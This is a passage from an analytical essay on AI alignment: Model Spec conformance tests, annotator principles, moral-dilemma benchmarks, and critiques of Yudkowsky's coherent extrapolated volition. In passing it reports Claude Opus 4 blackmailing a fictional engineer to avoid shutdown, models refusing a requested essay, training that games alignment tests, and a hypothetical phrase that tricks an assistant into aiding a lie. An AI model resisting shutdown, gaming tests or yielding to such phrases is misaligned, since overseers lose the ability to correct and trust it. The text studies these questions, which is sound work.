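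The result also depends heavily on the judges. If one objection from any judge is enough to flag a reply, the figure for the high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent of replies, and the other two judges flagged about 36 percent each. Any two judges agreed about 72 percent of the time on average, while judges who flagged 40 percent of replies at random would agree 52 percent of the time. *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.42, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

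### Faults in the text

The individual scenarios are better evidence of faults in the specification than the overall rates are. Some exposed a contradiction between the Model Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" and its restrictions on information that could cause harm. When a request had both a plausible research use and a dangerous one that the document didn't list, a model broke one of these principles whether it answered or refused.

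Other scenarios exposed vague wording. One was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness and another the market, and both broke the instruction to take an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists on questions like this. If they are right, OpenAI would have to say which departures from neutrality it accepts.

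The Model Spec could also be too permissive to distinguish a good reply from a poor one. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defense tools. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but the judges passed all the replies.

In another scenario, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the Model Spec told models to present perspectives from across the range of opinion. They cite an example in the Model Spec where the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. This example supports their reading less than they suggest, because a business plan for a legal product needn't contain false statements,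 whereas the essay would have to defend a false conclusion. The refusals might still violate the Model Spec, but the tobacco example doesn't settle the question, because readers can disagree about which features of an example matter.

The judges disagreed in similar ways. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged the reply compliant because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. The Model Spec evidently hadn't made clear whether a model can break that requirement by omission. A developer can fix such a gap with one sentence or a well-chosen example, so this kind of disagreement is more useful than another violation rate.

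Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 version of OpenAI's text, which OpenAI has since revised several times. A newer version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), appeared that October. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October 2026 version adds a subsection on using context to understand what people intend, which bears on the conflict over assuming good intentions. A new test would be needed to show whether these changes fixed the faults. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one, both philosophically and in practice. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Anthropic's current constitution appeared after the study, so the study's violation rates don't apply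 to it.

### Who applies the principles

Better drafting will not remove every gap. Many alignment methods depend on annotators, either people or models, who choose the better of two replies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much of this choice a list of principles leaves open. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o say which reply in each pair fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. There are three possible results:

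- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a reply, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one reply and some favor the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either reply.

In two widely used sets of training data, principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Annotators have to use their own judgment in these cases, and when no principle favors either option. Rewriting the list may not help much, because adding principles to cover more cases tends to create new conflicts, and narrowing them to reduce conflict leaves more cases uncovered.

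Even when the principles agreed on a reply, human annotators chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. They picked the 21 principles themselves because neither dataset came with a full list, so the annotators may have followed a consideration that isn't among them. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In reflective equilibrium, a verdict that goes against every listed principle may be a reason to revise the list.

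They also estimated how strongly annotators prioritize each principle, using the method that ranks chess players by who beats whom. If two principles $c$ and $c'$ conflict, the estimated chance that an annotator sides with $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c - w_{c'})}},$$

where $w_c$ and $w_{c'}$ are their priority weights. Principles with equal weights each win half the time, and a principle whose weight is higher by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time. The human annotators gave especially high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, though no principle won every conflict.

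Much of this ordering did not carry over to the final models. On Anthropic's data, the reward models, which learn to predict annotators' choices, ranked 14 to 21 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. The two language models trained with those reward models reversed 44 and 71 percent of pairs, slightly more than before the training. A company could therefore write a careful specification, hire careful annotators and still get a model with different priorities. These models were small by today's standards, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial ones.

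Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to apply general principles to unforeseen cases. But judges usually explain their decisions, and higher courts can review them. An annotator's choice records only which reply they preferred, not why. If annotators recorded their reasons for at least the difficult choices, developers could distinguish mistakes from sensible exceptions.

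*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a philosophical account of the same problem, drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. On this view, part of what a principle requires becomes clear only when someone considers a particular case. In the case of the hidden diagnosis, for example, someone applying "avoid harm" has to decide whether deceiving a husband counts as harming him. Adding more principles can't remove this step, because someone would have to interpret those too.

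Written principles still rule out many replies, and they give critics something to cite when a company ignores them. But the argument means that agreeing with a principle commits people to less than they may think, since they may have different applications in mind.

Razeghi also draws a practical conclusion about tests that use fixed replies. Suppose a benchmark offers a model two responses to the woman's request, one that writes the excuse and one that flatly refuses, and the model picks the refusal. Left to write its own response, it might ask her a question, suggest ways to tell her husband, or refuse and then explain how other people keep such secrets. The benchmark can't detect any of these. If $R_{\text{own}}$ is the failure rate of the model's own replies and $R_{\text{fixed}}$ the failure rate of the replies in the benchmark, then

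$$|R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{fixed}}| \le \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of replies. If the benchmark contains only replies that the model would almost never write, TV is close to 1 and the benchmark puts almost no limit on how often the model fails in use.

### Starting from cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed relying more on cases. The process starts with real questions from online forums and existing case studies. Experts discuss which features of a question affect how it should be answered, a language model varies those features to produce new cases, and members of the public rate possible answers to each one. An AI system can then use the rated cases as precedents.

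The early stages were tried on legal advice, with 33 initial questions and 20 legal experts in six workshops. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the question in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or shared it with the company.

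For the diagnosis case, this method would probably produce a version in which the woman's illness is contagious. Many readers who would help her in the original case would refuse in that one, which would show that the risk to her husband's health matters to them. A general question about privacy and honesty might never have revealed this.

Feng and colleagues offered their method as a complement to written principles, and it probably couldn't replace them. An assistant that relies on precedents has to decide which earlier case a new request most resembles. If one precedent involves a contagious illness and another an inquisitive employer, the assistant has to choose between them based on which features matter, and a statement of which features matter is close to a principle.

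The basic idea of reflective equilibrium is to use cases and principles to correct each other. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that companies already do something similar when they train language models. People's ratings of replies supply judgments about cases, a constitution supplies principles, and developers keep adjusting the model as tests reveal problems. Brophy thinks companies should adopt the method openly because doing so would give them a reason to revise their principles as well as their models.

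Brophy admits that the comparison has limits. A language model may not understand anything, and in the training he describes, the constitution stays fixed while the model changes, whereas reflective equilibrium requires adjustment on both sides. OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec come closer to this two-way adjustment, but in that case the company seeks equilibrium, and the model is only part of its evidence.

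The comparison has another problem. Rawls's filter excluded verdicts reached by consciously applying a principle, but in constitutional training a model reaches its verdicts by applying the constitution. If the constitution requires it to respect the user's privacy and it therefore approves of the woman's excuse, its approval gives the company no independent reason to think the constitution is right. The company needs verdicts from people or models that haven't used the document, but quick ratings by annotators don't meet Rawls's other conditions very well.

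### Models as judges of cases

Companies and researchers now rely on models to judge far more scenarios than people could, which only works if the models' verdicts are reasonably steady. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models usually favored doing nothing, more strongly than people did.

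In a second experiment, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", which people didn't. Such a model could answer "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it. In the diagnosis case, it would advise against both writing the excuse and withholding it. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Comparing models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely cause.

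The framing effects described earlier change some people's verdicts, but different people may err in different directions. Copies of the same model tend to share a bias, so asking a thousand copies would only repeat the mistake. A tester can check for framing effects by asking each question in both forms and discarding verdicts that contradict each other. This removes the worst cases, but a model can be consistent and still favor inaction too strongly.

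The answers a test allows also affect its results. Some researchers had found that models endorse one set of values when asked directly and follow another in particular situations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this gap between *stated* and *revealed* preferences depends on how testers ask. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action served some of the values. This produced two rankings of the values for each model, which they compared by rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

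| Answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| A forced choice in both tests | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed only in the abstract test | Much higher; for one large Llama model, about 0.7 instead of 0.2 |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed in both tests | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the models could decline to choose between values in the abstract, they declined at least 48 percent of the time. They presumably had firmer preferences in the comparisons where they still chose, which would explain why those answers matched their choices in the dilemmas better. In the last row, many models rarely chose in the dilemmas either, so their rankings were based on few choices. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models acted against their stated values.

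Someone who wants to show that models are hypocritical, or that they are consistent, could get that result by choosing the test format. A similar issue arose with the Moral Machine when critics added the option of treating everyone equally. "It depends" is often the best answer to an abstract question about whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, so testers who throw it out are discarding a considered view. But when an assistant is actually in use, it has to send the user some reply. It would be better to let models answer the dilemmas in their own words and then classify what they did, including any questions they asked.

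Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. So including the principles a model endorses in its instructions may not be enough to make it follow them.

Asking the model to check its work seems more promising. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models draft a reply, rate it from 1 to 5 against each principle, and revise it if any rating fell below 3. This reduced serious violations. Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at noticing violations than at avoiding them. If so, a model can be a useful judge of replies even when its own first replies are poor.

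In a later paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to do this checking themselves. A judging model preferred the trained models' replies in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with models that had only received the principles as instructions, even though the principles tested were absent from the training. The researchers had checked the judge against human opinion, but they left out legal questions because they had difficulty validating it there. Anyone using a model to judge cases about medical secrets between spouses would need to check it against human opinion on such cases too.

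Using judges from different companies, as Zhang and colleagues did, partly protects against the faults of any one model, but less so if the judges have all learned the same habits from similar training data.

### What a passing score leaves open

Some scenario tests have answers that hardly anyone disputes. Brophy describes one from May 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. A model that does this has failed, whatever one thinks about privacy or marriage. It is much less clear what we learn when a later model passes.

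In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, training a model directly on cases like those in a test raised its score on that test but didn't improve its behavior in separate audits. Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the situation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

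Training a model on cases similar to a test scenario can make the test nearly useless. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with good values passes 95 percent of the time and one with bad values passes 20 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has good values by 0.95/0.20, or almost 5. If training on similar cases raises the pass rate of the model with bad values to 90 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. It is then almost no evidence of good values, even if the scenario and the reply are the same as before.

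A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model. Changing the names or setting of a familiar scenario may not solve this problem, because the model could have learned to handle the whole type. An audit that looks for bad behavior in unrelated situations is a better check. But the result does not mean developers should stop training models on cases. The training on advice about dilemmas also used cases, and it worked better, perhaps because it taught the model reasons that apply in other situations.

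LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, raises a different objection to tests whose answers people dispute. Engineers have used trolley-style dilemmas to check whether machines, especially self-driving cars, make ethical decisions. LaCroix argues that this misunderstands the purpose of dilemmas, which philosophers use to find out which features of a situation affect our judgments and to challenge principles. A dilemma can do this without an agreed answer, but a benchmark needs a correct answer to score against. If its designers use the most popular answer instead, a high score shows only that the machine agrees with most survey respondents.

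This is a strong objection to grading models' replies to the diagnosis case. A developer who marked every excuse as a failure would be measuring whether the model agreed with them. The objection is much weaker against the blackmail test, where the correct answer isn't in doubt. LaCroix also accepts that dilemmas have other legitimate uses in machine ethics. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because they use disagreement over a hard case to find unclear passages in a specification, and don't need to know which reply was right.

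The diagnosis case could still contribute to a score if the developer changed what it measures. The developer could vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the woman's name or whether the question expects a "yes" or a "no", and count how often the model's response reverses. The developer could also make the illness contagious and check whether the model accounts for the added danger. People who disagree about the original request can agree that a good assistant should pass both tests.

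## Coherent extrapolated volition, whose author discouraged talk of outcomes

A developer can test an existing model by reading its replies, but nobody has built a system that carries out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People can judge CEV only by argument and by imagining its outcomes, and its author discouraged talk of those outcomes.

### A procedure for asking what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out what someone would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a principled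 reason, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

CEV would extrapolate the wishes of everyone now alive, including how people would influence each other as they "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where the resulting wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

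Despite its name, the proposal allows for people's wishes to conflict. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should keep them from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over the toppings. If it finds no agreement on anything, it should shut down safely.

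Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would want to put in its place, which could be a different AI, a constitution or nothing. He distinguishes this from a "Nice Place to Live", a picture of the world that might result. In his own picture, the AI sets a few background rules that people can learn and doesn't manage individual lives. He kept those rules out of the procedure because they were guesses and might be hard to remove later.

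### Paying to argue about outcomes

As an experiment, Yudkowsky announced that anyone who wanted to argue on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would output, or what kind of world it would create, had to donate to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, and $200 bought a year. A donor who gave $1,000 could argue until the Singularity, the expected arrival of superhuman AI. Past donations counted.

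People could still discuss technical questions or point out problems for free, but Yudkowsky warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". The exemption is hard to apply because serious objections often take this form. For example, the objection "CEV would let a majority exclude a minority, which could be a problem if most people are selfish" describes both an outcome and a possible fault in the procedure.

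Yudkowsky advised students of the subject to look to "the structure, not the content". He used plenty of examples himself, but he wanted to discourage guessing what humanity would turn out to want.

### His reasons

Yudkowsky thought arguing about outcomes was fun, and he worried that it distracted people from the harder problem of making an AI pursue any chosen aim at all. He expected that AI would kill everyone if nobody solved that problem, regardless of what its designers wanted. He compared people who argue about the aim to would-be revolutionaries who spend their days in cafes writing constitutions.

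This is a good reason for a small group to ration its time, but it doesn't affect whether an objection is correct. Yudkowsky also wrote that a project can fail as easily on the last step, choosing the aim, as on the first. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in a later version of CEV and writes that nobody had noticed it for over a decade. By his own account, though, the faulty negotiating scheme dates from 2009 and became part of CEV only in 2016, so the flaw went unnoticed in CEV itself for about seven years. The flaw was in the structure, which is where Yudkowsky told people to look, but Cederborg demonstrated it with a scenario about an outcome.

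CEV's output is also unpredictable by design, since it depends on knowledge and arguments that nobody has yet. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. This is a good objection to forecasting what CEV would do. It doesn't affect conditional claims that follow from the procedure's rules, such as the claim that if a majority were selfish, CEV would let them exclude everyone else.

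Unpredictability is a problem for CEV's defenders too, because they can't promise a good result without predicting something about it. Yudkowsky makes such a prediction when he suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast might wish each other harm, but people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King wish everyone well, so their wishes add up. If he can support CEV with such a prediction, critics should be free to answer with their own.

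Yudkowsky also discouraged talk of outcomes because present-day revulsion is a poor test of the future. He imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake if it led to this. He concludes that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good it is. Like Singer in his attack on trolley intuitions, he attributes a reaction to something morally irrelevant, in this case when the person judging was born.

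If he is right, a first reaction of horror is almost no evidence that a future is bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of good futures and 99 percent of bad ones would horrify a present-day judge. Horror then multiplies the odds that a future is bad by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. But suppose that after someone spends a month explaining each future, the judge still objects to 20 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones. An objection made after the explanation multiplies the odds by 4.5.

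Yudkowsky similarly measures the *distance* of an extrapolated wish partly by how hard it would be to explain to the person today. He thinks that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", though he says different precautions apply to a superintelligence.

The comparison with 1800 also works only because we think 2000 was better in the relevant ways. Someone from 1800 would have been right to be horrified by the twentieth century's death camps. So the comparison is a reason to examine our revulsion, and perhaps discount it, but not to ignore it.

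Yudkowsky's strongest reason is that people who adjust the procedure until it gives the answer they want defeat its purpose. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He wouldn't want them to keep checking the output until it showed Islam triumphant, so he shouldn't keep checking it for his own values either. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, but both could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence.

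Yudkowsky would even limit the programmers to about three tries at adjusting the procedure. Choosing freely among $n$ acceptable procedures gives them $\log_2 n$ bits of influence over the future, so three tries give them about 1.6 bits and sixteen give them 4. Arbital adds that after a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Training a model on its own test cases causes a similar problem.

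Yudkowsky's case against discussing outcomes can't rule out every revision prompted by one. He concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, so the programmers can't avoid shaping the result. People could accept some repairs, such as making sure that nobody counts twice, without knowing whose values would benefit. Such a repair seems legitimate even if an alarming scenario prompted it, but a rule added to make one side win does not.

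### Eighty percent against twenty

Yudkowsky himself raises the most troubling outcome in the essay, which he calls "a real possibility". If only 20 percent of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation, the other 80 percent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. They might also disenfranchise the 20 percent, or make sure they grow up selfish too.

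A questioner quotes the passage back to Yudkowsky and calls it very uncomfortable, but can't at first explain why. Yudkowsky suggests that the questioner thinks some things are wrong whatever anyone believes, while CEV seems to put them to a vote. But he says an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people, because nobody has recorded them anywhere else. If most extrapolated people don't recognize a right, it may lose the vote. He asks whether the questioner would want a small minority to have power over everyone else because it perceives a right that the others don't.

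The questioner replies, "Not over me, but over themselves", and then identifies the worry as coercion. Yudkowsky admits that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things", but he won't write a bill of rights into the procedure because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world. He instead proposes a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but neither they nor the judge would be allowed to edit the result.

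In his reply, Yudkowsky candidly gives up any claim that CEV guarantees minority rights. He also gives concrete outcomes considerable weight, since the Last Judge's only job is to make a case judgment about one. The judge would be useless if present-day revulsion were worthless. Yudkowsky wasn't certain that the final theory would require a judge, but his proposing one suggests that he objected less to judging outcomes than to judging imaginary ones early and repeatedly.

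Yudkowsky says earlier in the essay that coherence isn't a simple majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Such a rule could protect the 20 percent. But he then worried that forcing people to compromise would make it too hard to replace a bad procedure with a better one, so he moved the rules about agreement to his picture of a Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but he no longer promised that they would, which leaves the 20 percent without guaranteed protection. Readers who look only at the structure could easily miss this further weakness, which the case of the 80 percent makes obvious.

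Arbital's later account does more to deal with this danger. It supposes that 90 percent of people would, even after extrapolation, happily create artificial people and hurt them, and it suggests the following steps:

1. Extrapolate everyone's volition.
2. Extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors alone, and let it approve or reject the first result without changing it.
3. If it rejects the result, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
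4. Let the contributors' volition vote again, and shut down if it rejects this result too.

This replaces the Last Judge, who might react like an American from 1800, with judges whose views the AI has extrapolated. It also gives the contributors a privilege that CEV had tried to deny them, though that privilege is only a veto. It is debatable whether the change justifies the privilege. But in 2004 Yudkowsky had called it dangerous to tinker with the procedure to exclude this outcome, and the later account includes a fallback because of it.

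### Infants and smiley faces

Yudkowsky himself uses a concrete outcome to argue against a rival proposal. Some people asked why an AI shouldn't follow each person's individual volition, which would avoid the risk of majority tyranny. He replies that doing this for infants would be "following philosophy off a cliff". A six-month-old doesn't wish to become a human adult, and the expectation that it will comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only what is in the infant's mind might turn it into a strange "super-infant" instead.

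Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that an individual procedure would consider nothing outside the infant unless the infant's own volition required it. He also argues that a collective procedure can switch to an individual one, but not the reverse, so starting with the collective version leaves more options open. However, the 80 percent could also irreversibly vote out the 20 percent, who would have no later chance to correct the decision.

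The rest of the argument depends on our reaction to what happens to the infants. Yudkowsky grants that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with letting the infants go their own way. If that possibility weakens a reader's objection to CEV, it equally weakens Yudkowsky's objection to individual volition. Both cases deserve some weight, but neither is decisive alone.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, criticizes another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI learns to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard had proposed basing an AI's values on human expressions of happiness, and he objects that the superintelligence in the story would have to be worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls and drawings. This is a fair challenge to the story as a forecast but a weaker reply to the worry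 behind it, because an AI could know the difference and still pursue the faces if its training had rewarded them.

Hibbard's main objections to CEV don't require anyone to imagine its output. He doubts that extrapolated wishes would converge, and points out that a safe shutdown wouldn't stop other people from building a dangerous AI by other means.

### The critics' scenarios

Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is a short story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute is a week from running CEV, and a rival called Dr. Evil can't catch up. But he can scan his own brain and run it as software. CEV gives every human equal weight, so he plans to make a trillion copies of himself, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 percent of the total weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, so he compresses them after giving each one a unique experience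 to make it count as a separate person.

The story leaves out Dr. Evil's goals, and the attack works whatever they are. It therefore shows a gap in the procedure, which has no rule for counting people. The gap matters even without bad intent. A commenter imagined a scientist who copies himself trillions of times to test hypotheses and happens to be doing this when CEV starts.

The obvious fixes have problems of their own. The AI could count only people alive in 2000, but that rewards groups that had grown quickly before then, and it's unclear why 1900 wouldn't be fairer. It could consider every possible human mind, but then someone has to define "human". If the designers pick a typical mind as the standard, they control the result. They could average existing minds instead, but Dr. Evil's copies would dominate the average. Arbital defends counting everyone now alive as the simplest cutoff,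 but that doesn't settle whether a compressed copy is alive.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, criticizes how a later version settles disagreements. Each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. To give minorities some bargaining power, the delegates negotiate as if a random draw would decide the vote, although it won't. If a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, their delegates can demand a great deal in return for giving up their small chance of winning the draw.

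In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave figures for it. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If all the others would choose Heaven, the value of the random draw to an ordinary person is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01.$$

That is worse than an empty future, which has a value of 0, so ordinary delegates would let the fanatics have everything in return for doing no harm. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad, the value would be about −9, and the delegates would vote for a punishment almost nine times as bad as Heaven is good to avoid the draw. The rarity of fanatics doesn't help much, because a superintelligence could probably imagine a punishment terrible enough to make up for their small numbers.

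Yudkowsky called this a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to begin with the random draw. Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it shows concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. Someone who believes that suffering saves heretics' souls might claim concern for their well-being, though Cederborg expects any commonsense reading to exclude that. A reviewer of the post noted that the same problem could arise with five people choosing between cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist. The flaw is in the bargaining rule and doesn't depend on the eternal torments that make the scenario memorable.

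Armstrong (2013) attacks extrapolation itself in *Mahatma Armstrong*. He imagines becoming more altruistic in small steps until, as one commenter described it, he is being altruistic toward rocks. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined giving the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. Another commenter continued the joke by having the human ask the AI to make him smart enough to answer, and the AI ask for a rule about which ways of making him smarter are safe.

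Yudkowsky's question is useful to whoever has to repair the procedure, but a critic doesn't have to answer it, because a counterexample can expose a fault before anyone knows how to fix it. Another reader in the discussion compared judging the story by its ending to opposing rights for black people in the eighteenth century because women might be next. That reader also found the story ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each step. Checking the steps is the better test, since it doesn't require us to trust our reaction to the final values.

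| Scenario | What it attacks | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil's trillion copies | The procedure: who counts | A rule for counting people |
| Fanatics in the parliament | The procedure: how people bargain | A different starting point for negotiations |
| Altruism toward rocks | The procedure, if it allows every step | A rule that forbids one of the steps |
| 80 percent disenfranchise 20 percent | The procedure's lack of protection; how likely this is remains a guess | A safeguard, or evidence that extrapolated people would be kinder |
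| CEV turns out to favor one political party | A guessed output | Nothing, until someone shows why the procedure would favor it |

The last row comes from Yudkowsky's complaint about people who wanted to argue over whether CEV would favor Democrats or Republicans. The case of the woman hiding her diagnosis would also belong in that row if a critic only asserted that CEV would help her deceive her husband. Extrapolated humanity might prefer honesty between spouses, or might leave such matters to the couple, as with the pizza toppings. To use the case as an objection to the procedure, the critic would have to identify a rule that makes the AI write the excuse, given some assumption about what people want.

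## When withholding examples is defensible

A general claim is harder to check when its author won't give an example. Yudkowsky discouraged examples in an unusual way, by charging a fee to argue about CEV's outcomes. More often, authors explain that an example would be dangerous, would ruin a test, is impossible to predict, or would distract readers from the main point. Any of these reasons can be true, but an author who has no example can also use them as an excuse.

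### Examples that would do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The obvious example is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But a general idea may be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Bostrom thinks even drawing attention to published facts can be dangerous, because people who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and what experts worry about most can show them where to start.

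Suppose, as before, that telling an assistant "I have thought about this for years" reliably gets it to help with a lie. A researcher who publishes the phrase gives it to everyone who wants to lie. She could instead send the phrase to the assistant's company and publish only the general fault, which is that the assistant believes whatever users say about how much they have reflected. Some readers would still find a phrase that works, but fewer than if she had published one.

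Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI development is dangerous, that information is hazardous in Bostrom's sense.

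But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's business. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, cites an Associated Press report in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on two grounds: the details had commercial value, and rival labs might learn from them how to speed up their own work. Readers can't tell which reason explains any particular redaction. Concealment can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

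Still, a secret can be dangerous even if a company profits from keeping it. The decision to withhold an example should depend on how much the missing detail would help someone do harm, compared with how much readers would learn from it. Bostrom catalogs hazards in his paper and deliberately leaves that comparison to others. METR made the comparison a little easier by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

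### Examples that would spoil a test

Some examples are harmless but lose their value once people know them. Bostrom lists several kinds of ignorance that almost everyone accepts, including the kind that lets medical researchers measure the placebo effect. A *held-out scenario* is a test case that testers hide from the people or systems they are testing, so that nobody can prepare for that case.

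AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so solutions published with a test will probably end up in the training data. This problem is called *benchmark contamination*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes it in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses to measure what AI systems can do. METR acknowledges that about 34 percent of these tasks, 64 in all, have public solutions. Its benchmark of long tasks uses 97 of the HCAST tasks, and it is unclear how many of those 97 have public solutions.

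Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model can solve half of them without having seen the solutions, but it has also memorized the public solutions to 34. It gets all 34 right, plus half of the other 66, and scores 67 instead of 50. A tester who compared the two groups would see a score of 100 percent on the tasks with public solutions and 50 percent on the rest. That gap would be strong evidence of memorization, unless the tasks with public solutions were also much easier.

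A model can score higher on a test without memorizing the answers. *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on similar cases can raise a test score without improving behavior elsewhere. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. Unpublished tests are one remedy. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it relied partly on early results from several evaluations it had not released.

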